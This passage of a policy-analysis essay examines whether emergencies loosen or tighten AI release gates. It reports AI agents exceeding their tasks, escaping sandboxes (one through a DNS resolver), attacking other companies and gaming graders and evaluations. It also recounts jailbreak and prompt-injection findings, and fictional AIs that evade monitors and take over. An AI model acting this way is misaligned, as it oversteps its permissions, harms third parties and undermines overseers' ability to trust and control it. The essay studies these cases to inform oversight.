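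In other ways the idea fits badly. NASA started with a clear standard that gas should not damage the rings. AI companies never had an agreed minimum testing time, and the European figure arrived after the steepest reported cuts. NASA's staff also hardly noticed their standard changing, while AI companies have often changed theirs knowingly. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause, in some cases citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode, but notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk.

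Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* offers a simpler explanation. Companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance will predictably weaken those rules when following them puts the companies at a competitive disadvantage. This explains the deliberate changes better than normalization does. It also suggests a different remedy, because reminding staff of the original standard helps against unnoticed drift but will do little for a company that remembers the standard and thinks it can't follow it and stay competitive.

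Normalization also depends on nothing going badly wrong. The Hugging Face attack interrupted that run of apparent success, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training in response. NASA kept flying after several similarly clear warnings, but those came from its own rockets. OpenAI could hardly treat a break-in at another company as normal.

### When one leads to the other

A release gate that has already eroded should be easier to suspend. A president who wanted an untested model during a cyberattack could point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment when there was no crisis, and staff who objected would have no firm rule to defend.

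Erosion also gives officials less reason to suspend a gate. Waiting for a 20-day test could do great harm during an attack on the power grid, but an official might wait for a three-day one. The model would then pass a formal check that was too short to reveal much. Erosion therefore weakens premise 4 of the argument from emergency, that the skipped test would have exposed the misaligned system.

Suspensions can also set a new baseline. The FDA's looser rules for home monitoring devices began as a temporary COVID policy and became a lasting one in 2023. At NASA, each safe landing after a waiver of the launch constraint made the next waiver easier to justify. If a government waived testing separately for each new AI model, it would eventually be hard to tell whether the release gate was suspended or gone.

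For frontier AI, the evidence up to December 2026 fits erosion better than emergency suspension. Companies have narrowed definitions, softened promises and often given outside testers too little time, and none of them declared an emergency to do it. This comparison is tilted a little towards erosion, because erosion can happen at every release while a suspension needs a serious crisis. The erosion has also been uneven. OpenAI's internal checks became stronger in 2026, and its leadership shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on them. Outside testers gained deeper access in some cases, but still depended on the developer for permission and time.

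## The change of mission at government AI testing institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their government AI testing institutes. Both institutes continued to examine models, and neither government declared an emergency or waived a test. But if a tester stops looking for one kind of danger, that can be as serious as cancelling a test, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

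Both institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The British one set out to study weapons risks and the possibility that humanity might lose control of a superintelligent AI (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Neither can block a release, and both rely on companies to give them access voluntarily.

### Two renamings

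Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change" and cites its chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying it had focused on security from the start.

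The announcement covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not afford to ignore them. The same day, the government told Parliament that the institute was critical to this work and promised to share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025)).

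The United States followed on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its new tasks. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators.

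| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Work on bias and freedom of speech | Standards that Lutnick thought limited innovators |
| Keep | Research on the most serious risks | Voluntary agreements and tests for national security risks |
| Start | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office | A stronger focus on foreign models and international competition |
| Other duties | Work with defence scientists and the intelligence community | Help industry and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation |
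| Loss of control | Missing from the announcement, but in Kyle's letter | Not mentioned |

CAISI's task list includes a search for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. A misaligned American model might also behave covertly and maliciously. CAISI could test for this, since the dangers on the list are only examples, but the list does not require it.

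Neither announcement gave figures for staff or budget. The British institute gained a team, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The American institute started much smaller, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that the institute's new agreement for outside research partners no longer listed AI safety among the skills expected of them. The new name in June therefore confirmed a change that was already under way.

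The institutes' agreements with companies survived the change of mission. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to their models before and after release, and OpenAI was still describing joint work with both governments' testers in September 2025. Britain announced its institute's new name together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. A separate government unit negotiated that agreement, but the agreement made the government a potential customer of a company whose models its institute tests.

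### What the two bodies tested

The British institute still tests for loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and money. That December, it reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. These tests measure ability in controlled settings, so they don't show that a model would try to escape.

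The clearest British evidence about model behaviour came from a hacking test in which the institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and internet access was deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. In October it published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's.

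A security test can therefore expose a model that exceeds its authority, but only if somebody examines how the model reached its answer. A score based only on whether it found the data would have missed the problem. Testers also need enough runs. At a rate of 9 in 43, and if runs are independent, the chance that the problem appears in none of three runs is (34/43)³, or about 49 per cent. For ten runs it is about 10 per cent. A tester with access for only a day or two might easily have missed it.

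Other British work is closer to ordinary security or social research. The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute also published a large study of how AI models persuade people, which shows that its work under the security mission is not limited to weapons and crime.

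CAISI's best-known evaluation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. These results are useful for choosing a model, but they concern what outsiders can make a model do and don't show what it might do in pursuit of its own goals.

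CAISI has also examined American systems. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that together could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That December, CAISI researchers described how models had cheated on evaluations, for example by looking up solutions to hacking challenges online. Of these published projects, this is the closest to a test for misalignment, although the researchers were mainly concerned with whether the scores could be trusted.

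The National Security Agency's classified tests under the June 2026 order also measure hacking ability. Britain still regularly tests for loss of control, while the known American work mainly covers foreign models and cyber, biological and chemical risks. Other classified tests may cover other risks, but the public can't check.

The British institute regards loss of control as an unsolved problem. It said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

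### The dispute over early access

Most of the models the British institute wants to test belong to American companies, which gives the American government influence over what the institute sees. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic launched the model without British testing on 1 September 2026 and said that only American organisations could use it for now, while the company worked with the US government to extend access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

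A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Deccan Chronicle published as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

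A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense for models that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, since every new user is a possible source of a leak. But the institute belongs to a close ally and already had experience testing such models. Giving it access would probably have added little risk, and its results might have helped American officials find problems.

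The official also said that the developers are American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet according to Jones, the British institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for hacking, in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. That would fit the policy if American officials had finished with Astra first. Otherwise, the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

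The institute can miss its whole pre-release test if it is asked to wait and the company doesn't also delay the release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to wait to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had come out two days before Politico's report. The institute could still use a released model like any other customer, but its hacking tests work best on versions without the public safeguards, and only the developer can supply those.

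On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without upsetting the White House. Reuters interpreted this as a softer stance on international AI safety, but its account, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), relies on the *Telegraph* report and includes no comment from the administration or the companies. Two days later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

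Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that Britain was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. That could make the position of the UK's AI Security Institute more awkward, because it needs AI companies' goodwill to see their models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow louder.

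The dispute is closer to gradual erosion than to emergency suspension, although the change came from one deliberate request instead of many small exceptions. That request removed an outside check for several weeks without a new law, a formal waiver or a published document. A government that wanted a model quickly in a crisis could do the same, and could truthfully say that external review had continued, because its own testers would still be examining the model.

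### A narrower mission or a stronger institution?

On a pessimistic reading, a security mission ties testing to the part of government most eager to use the model. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treats the British institute's partnership with defence scientists as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. In the United States the ties are closer. The National Security Agency belongs to the Department of Defense, which has orders to adopt AI faster, and CAISI is supposed to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation as well as test it.

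Defence officials care whether their systems obey orders. But in a war scare they would also have strong reasons to accept a short test, and they might see an enemy's use of AI as a more urgent danger than misalignment in their own systems. Combining the roles of tester and promoter has caused problems before, as with the Mark 14 torpedo.

On an optimistic reading, the change of mission helps testers draw on what security agencies know. Testers can't judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon unless they know which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Hacking tests also benefit from people who defend real networks, such as those at the National Cyber Security Centre, which works with the British institute. CAISI coordinates with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies.

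Security concerns also persuade politicians to act. The US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a way around its safeguards, not because of misalignment. The American safety institute had lost its main political sponsor when President Biden left office, so it may have needed a security mission to survive.

Britain's institute has gained influence since its name changed. In August 2026 the government chose Ollie Ilott to lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The next month the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to that taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). In November the institute's directors wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham,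 whose office published the letter. Burnham warned the same day that AI could outpace human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027.

This is good evidence of political backing but weaker evidence that the security mission produced it. Between the institute's change of name and its rise in influence, a new prime minister took office, models became stronger and a run of incidents occurred. Burnham was also talking about human control, which Kyle's announcement had left out.

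So far the optimistic reading fits Britain better than the United States. The British institute kept working on loss of control after the renaming, and it published embarrassing findings about an American company's model and about the institute's own test procedures. CAISI's public record is too narrow to show that it would publish such findings about a misaligned American model.

One way to tell the two readings apart would be to apply the same tests for covert behaviour to American and Chinese models and publish both sets of results. If CAISI looked for hidden goals only in Chinese models, that would strongly support the pessimistic reading. Budgets would also help, because a security mission could increase total funding while the share spent on misalignment fell.

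The best evidence of how the security mission affects safety testing would come from a model that the armed forces wanted and the testers thought unsafe for reasons other than hacking or weapons. If the testers could report their objection to someone outside the defence department, and the department then waited, the security mission would have strengthened the check on deployment. If the testers never ran the relevant test, they would have no objection to report, and officials could field the model without suspending any tests or release rules.

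## Whether AI-caused crises tighten or loosen release rules

Premise 3 of the argument from emergency is that people in a crisis waive a gate instead of tightening it. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, and their developers responded by stopping training runs, adding monitoring and holding models back. There is no public record of anyone waiving a safety test because of these intrusions. However, the developers chose the restrictions themselves, the pauses were short, and public releases largely continued.

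### Blaming a technology and needing it

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that pushes a problem up the public agenda. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such events briefly open a "policy window", in which advocates can win support for solutions they have already prepared. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depends largely on whether organised groups are ready to use it to demand change. On this theory, a disaster caused by AI should lead to stricter rules.

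The American drug law of 1962 fits the theory well. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was in trouble. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress then passed a strengthened bill, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October. It required companies to show that a new drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could sell a new drug if the agency didn't object within a fixed period.

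Kelsey had blocked thalidomide's approval under the existing rules, and Congress strengthened them anyway. The new requirement to prove that a drug worked had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It became law because Kefauver had it ready when the public demanded action.

Even a disaster that kills no one can have this effect. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and the small amount of radiation that escaped had no clear effect on public health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then imposed many new requirements. The plant's undamaged second reactor did not restart until 1985.

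The opposite prediction is that people who fear an enemy or a shortage will use whatever might help, tested or not. Germany has responded to crises in both ways with nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it closed eight reactors and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. Then Russia cut off Germany's gas, and the German parliament kept the last three reactors running until April 2023. It also excused them from a safety review normally due in 2019.

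This suggests a refinement of premise 3. A crisis tightens the rules for a technology that people blame for it, and loosens them for a technology that people hope will end it. With AI, competition from a close rival might also loosen the rules, because any delay could look dangerous.

### The intrusions of summer 2026

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents had broken out of their sandbox, the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them, and that hundreds had joined the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

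OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such training and evaluation runs of its more capable models, which was estimated to take about 20 per cent as much computing power as the runs themselves. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen a measure that used less computing power.

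*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the hacking began. The company therefore responded to the attack but not to the earlier warnings, as research on focusing events would predict.

People disagreed about what the incident meant. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked, and so had not gone rogue (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). If that is the whole explanation, a better sandbox might be enough. Anthropic's chief executive was more worried. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but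 more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. OpenAI addressed both explanations by strengthening the sandboxes and applying its alignment methods at more stages of training.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour in its own models and disclosed three escapes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. An outside testing partner had misconfigured the network isolation, and Claude models reached real systems and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

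The US government changed much less. The testing framework it completed in early August, weeks after the intrusions, was still voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials may have had little time to rethink a plan ordered in June, but they could still have asked Congress for compulsory tests.

### A second escape and a voluntary accord

The OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September had no permission to use the internet, but it sent its questions through a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient, although OpenAI's monitoring caught this escape quickly.

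OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. 北京商报 reports that the company abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. In October, OpenAI also ended all internet access during frontier training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

The pause did not apply to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's service for outside developers. OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, while training of its strongest models was paused. A week later it introduced products designed to act more persistently and independently, including a personal assistant. This is defensible because the escapes involved models in research and testing, which can have fewer safeguards than public products. Still, the September crisis tightened the rules on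 training and left those on public release roughly unchanged.

Washington's main response came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation, although it leaves room for later laws. The accord calls for more caution from companies, so it is not a waiver, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release.

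The rivalry with China continued throughout. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that the President had turned down calls for cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. But the White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei (2026) notes with approval in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

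### Anthropic slows down without an accident

In that second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

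Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The hold on releases is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer tightening its public release rules for a whole class of models.

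Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. He had, however, given two reasons for slowing down in September, the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The attack probably made a delay easier to justify without being its immediate cause.

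Outsiders could not easily tell how much the pause slowed Anthropic. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a deception on this scale. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but a single day's trading so soon after a stock market debut is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause.

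Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small because the delay holds up one stage of training at one company while smaller-scale research continues.

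### Attacks by people using AI

The autumn also brought a crisis in which people used AI for cyberattacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

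These attacks are closer to the crisis described in premise 3, because a government under attack has a reason to want better AI quickly. By early December, neither government was known to have issued a waiver or a new restriction in response to the reported rise. The British agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so officials had little need for an untested model. Tighter release rules would also have come too late to stop many of the attackers, who were using cheap open models that anyone could already download.

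| Date in 2026 | Event | Response | Effect on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 | Commerce Department restricts foreign access | Release harder until 30 June |
| July–August | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses some training and adds monitoring | Training harder |
| July–August | Anthropic discloses three escapes | Anthropic pauses some training and moves staff | Training harder |
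| September–October | An OpenAI agent reaches a chatbot | OpenAI pauses again, then ends internet access in frontier training | Training harder; releases continue |
| 29 September | Leaders meet after the run of incidents | Six companies sign the White House accord | More checks promised, none binding |
| September–December | More attacks by people using AI | British and US agencies issue warnings | No known change |
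| November | No new incident at Anthropic | Anthropic delays pretraining and holds general releases | Both harder |

### Testing the refinement

All four company responses in the table made development harder. If crises were equally likely to tighten or loosen a company's rules, the chance that all four would tighten them would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. But the four responses came from only two companies, and most followed the same run of incidents. If they amount to two independent cases, the chance is 25 per cent, so they are not strong evidence that crises tend to tighten rules.

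The incidents were also unusually likely to encourage caution, because when a company's own model escapes from a test, releasing the next model sooner does nothing to repair the damage. Premise 3 mainly concerns an official who thinks the untested system can help. The autumn attacks offered only a weak motive of that kind.

The refinement fits the pandemic better than a general claim that crises loosen rules. The FDA waived its review of antibody tests while officials saw them as a way to reopen the economy, then restored it when the tests became the problem. The refinement also fits the June restrictions on Fable 5, because the Commerce Department was worried about what attackers could do with the model.

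In one of several counterexamples, the February 2020 emergency declaration made it harder for American laboratories to supply COVID tests when they were badly needed. The tighter rule came from an old legal procedure that nobody had adjusted to the crisis, and had little to do with what people believed about the tests.

The White House's response is a more serious counterexample. By September 2026 AI was clearly the cause of the intrusions, yet the administration did not seek a binding release gate. That month it also weakened an outside check by asking developers to delay British testers' access to new models, although officials may have believed this tightened security.

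Anthropic's delay is a different kind of counterexample, because the company slowed down despite having close competitors and no recent accident to prompt it. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay across the whole country would have used up about 12 to 23 per cent of its lead over China. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic felt able to wait because safety problems had delayed OpenAI by a similar amount of time and Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, the refinement would still be partly right, since the deciding factor may be whether a competitor is catching up.

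Rivalry seems to have limited how much the rules tightened in 2026, but not to have reversed them. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland draws almost the opposite conclusion from the United States' short lead. Because the country can't safely slow down alone for long, he wants it to pause AI research immediately, negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail.

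Congress may still pass a law. It took 87 days in 1962, but Kefauver's bill was already before it. More than 130 days after the Hugging Face attack became public, Congress had passed no comparable law on AI. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as control of Congress is about to change hands. A few months of inaction do not show that the incidents had no effect on legislation, and the companies' pauses should not be counted as permanent reforms.

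### What players do in simulated crises

None of the 2026 incidents was a catastrophe. Amodei notes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so it is weak evidence of what a government would do after thousands of deaths or during a war. Crisis exercises can simulate those situations, but the players know they won't lose a job or an election over their decisions.

There is little published evidence from such exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Facilitators saw races between players become destabilising and unexpected crises change the course of a game. Players also reached international agreements, which were not always robust. These observations are useful, but testing premise 3 would require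 a count of how many teams relaxed their safety rules after a crisis and how many tightened them.

In a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, players responded to a crisis about as strictly as they could, according to one participant. Those taking part included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. After an AI system went conspicuously rogue, the players shut AI down internationally, even unplugging the servers. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most of the players agreed that it would probably find a way to expand its power.

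This is a single game recalled by one player, and whoever ran it decided what the rogue system could do. The players had come to discuss AI risk, so they were probably also more willing to shut AI systems down than a typical cabinet. Even so, premise 3 was false in this exercise, since the players tightened the rules as far as they could, and the takeover threat remained.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers an explanation for that kind of defeat. The paper separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before normal services resume. A hostile system may leave dormant copies on scattered devices, so restarting the network too early would restore the original danger. The most severe measures include cutting electricity, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore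 wants governments to secure food, medicine and backup power in advance, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it.

For accidents without a hostile AI behind them, the paper recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market falls. These would make a strict response faster and less dependent on a frightened official choosing caution. Speed was part of the difficulty in the Washington exercise, but the players had also switched off every AI system that might have been able to compete with the rogue one.

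## Deploying an untested stronger AI against an AI-caused emergency

People who can't stop an AI that has escaped human control may want to send a stronger AI after it before they have finished testing the stronger one. This is the most dangerous form of the argument from emergency, because the new system could be as misaligned as the one it is fighting. It could even be the same system, as in a 2025 book and a 2003 film.

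### Sable and the cancer plague

In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's way of thinking changes so much during an overnight test that Galvanic's monitors can no longer detect thoughts of escape. Galvanic releases the model to corporate customers days later. Sable steals a copy of its own weights, then breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with ones it has designed. Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public without noticing the swap.

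About five months later, Sable's main problem is competing AIs, including some in military laboratories it can't reach. To weaken people without losing the infrastructure they maintain, it looks for a disease that would let it choose whom to save. It builds a specialist biomedical AI, restricted so that it follows orders, and uses it to design a virus, which escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The virus causes what seems to be a mild cold and, about a month later, 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs treat only 8 of them and are in short supply.

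Sable-mini can propose a personal cure after analysing a patient's genome for an hour, so people use all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI models) to run it. Researchers halve the time per patient within a week. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population has died and labour shortages have ended all resistance to automation. The cancers later return, and factories build robots to replace the dead.

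The pandemic gives Sable computing power and a much larger role in the economy, but nobody waives a test to make this happen, because Sable-mini has already been released to the public. The plot would fit the argument from emergency better if Galvanic had been holding Sable-mini back for testing and released it early to fight the plague. Instead, the story points to a gap in release gates, which apply when a model comes out. Nobody in the story has to approve a huge increase in the model's use afterwards.

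Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds it implausible that Galvanic does no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. The first complaint is slightly too strong, because AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version, quotes a passage in which Galvanic diligently trains its models not to escape and has validated its methods on earlier models. The methods fail because Sable no longer thinks like those earlier models.

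The second complaint is stronger. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. In reality, OpenAI caught its own agents attacking another company in July 2026. A world with AI as capable as Sable would probably consider an AI culprit sooner than the people in the story do. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction, and they chose an especially slow and comprehensible route to it, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*

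### Skynet's virus

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines*, a computer virus spreads through the world's networks. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses the general in charge of Skynet, a military AI, to activate it to stop the virus. The general gives in, not knowing that Skynet is behind the virus, and Skynet starts a nuclear war the same day.

Accounts of the film differ slightly on the virus's purpose. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 3* describes it as a trick to make the armed forces grant Skynet autonomy, while Edwards, in *'Terminator 3': Average movie, fantastic ending*, emphasises that it gets Skynet into every computer system on the planet. Both can be true, since the virus gives Skynet somewhere to run and being activated gives it control of weapons.

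This is much closer to the argument from emergency than the Sable story is, because a general releases a system he had been holding back, and only because of the crisis. But his judgement is the only gate. It also isn't clear that a test would have stopped Skynet from spreading, though keeping it away from the weapons would have limited what it could do.

### When skipping a test is worth it

Suppose officials can use a new system now or wait D days for a test. If the emergency causes harm h each day, and the system would prevent a share e of it, waiting allows e × h × D more harm.

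There is also a chance p that the system has a dangerous flaw, which would do an amount of harm H. Using the system immediately therefore carries an expected harm of p × H. If the test has a chance q of catching the flaw, and officials would reject a system that failed, testing first reduces the expected harm to p × (1 − q) × H. The difference is p × q × H, so skipping the test is worth it only if

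e × h × D > p × q × H.

Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals and power grids kills 100 people a day. A new, untested AI system would prevent 30 per cent of these deaths, and testing it takes 14 days, so waiting for the test would lead to 0.3 × 100 × 14 = 420 preventable deaths. Suppose also that the system has a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw that would kill 10,000 people, and that the test would catch the flaw half the time. Skipping the test would then add 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths. This is fewer than 420, so officials should skip the test.

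All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on q and H. The table shows the expected deaths from skipping the test, compared with 420 from waiting.

| Deaths if the flaw takes effect (H) | Test catches 10% of flaws | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |

With a test that catches half of all flaws, the two sides are equal when H is 42,000. H usually matters most because its range is much wider than q's. If the flaw could kill all eight billion people, skipping the test would be justified only if the test had less than about one chance in 380,000 of catching the flaw. Some readers will see this as a defect in the method, since a large enough H would justify delaying almost any AI system for almost any test.

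The effect of q is also awkward, because the case for skipping a test is stronger when the test is worse. Officials lose less information by skipping it. A company could honestly make this argument about a three-day test that rarely finds anything, but officials should then ask why anyone relied on that test before the crisis.

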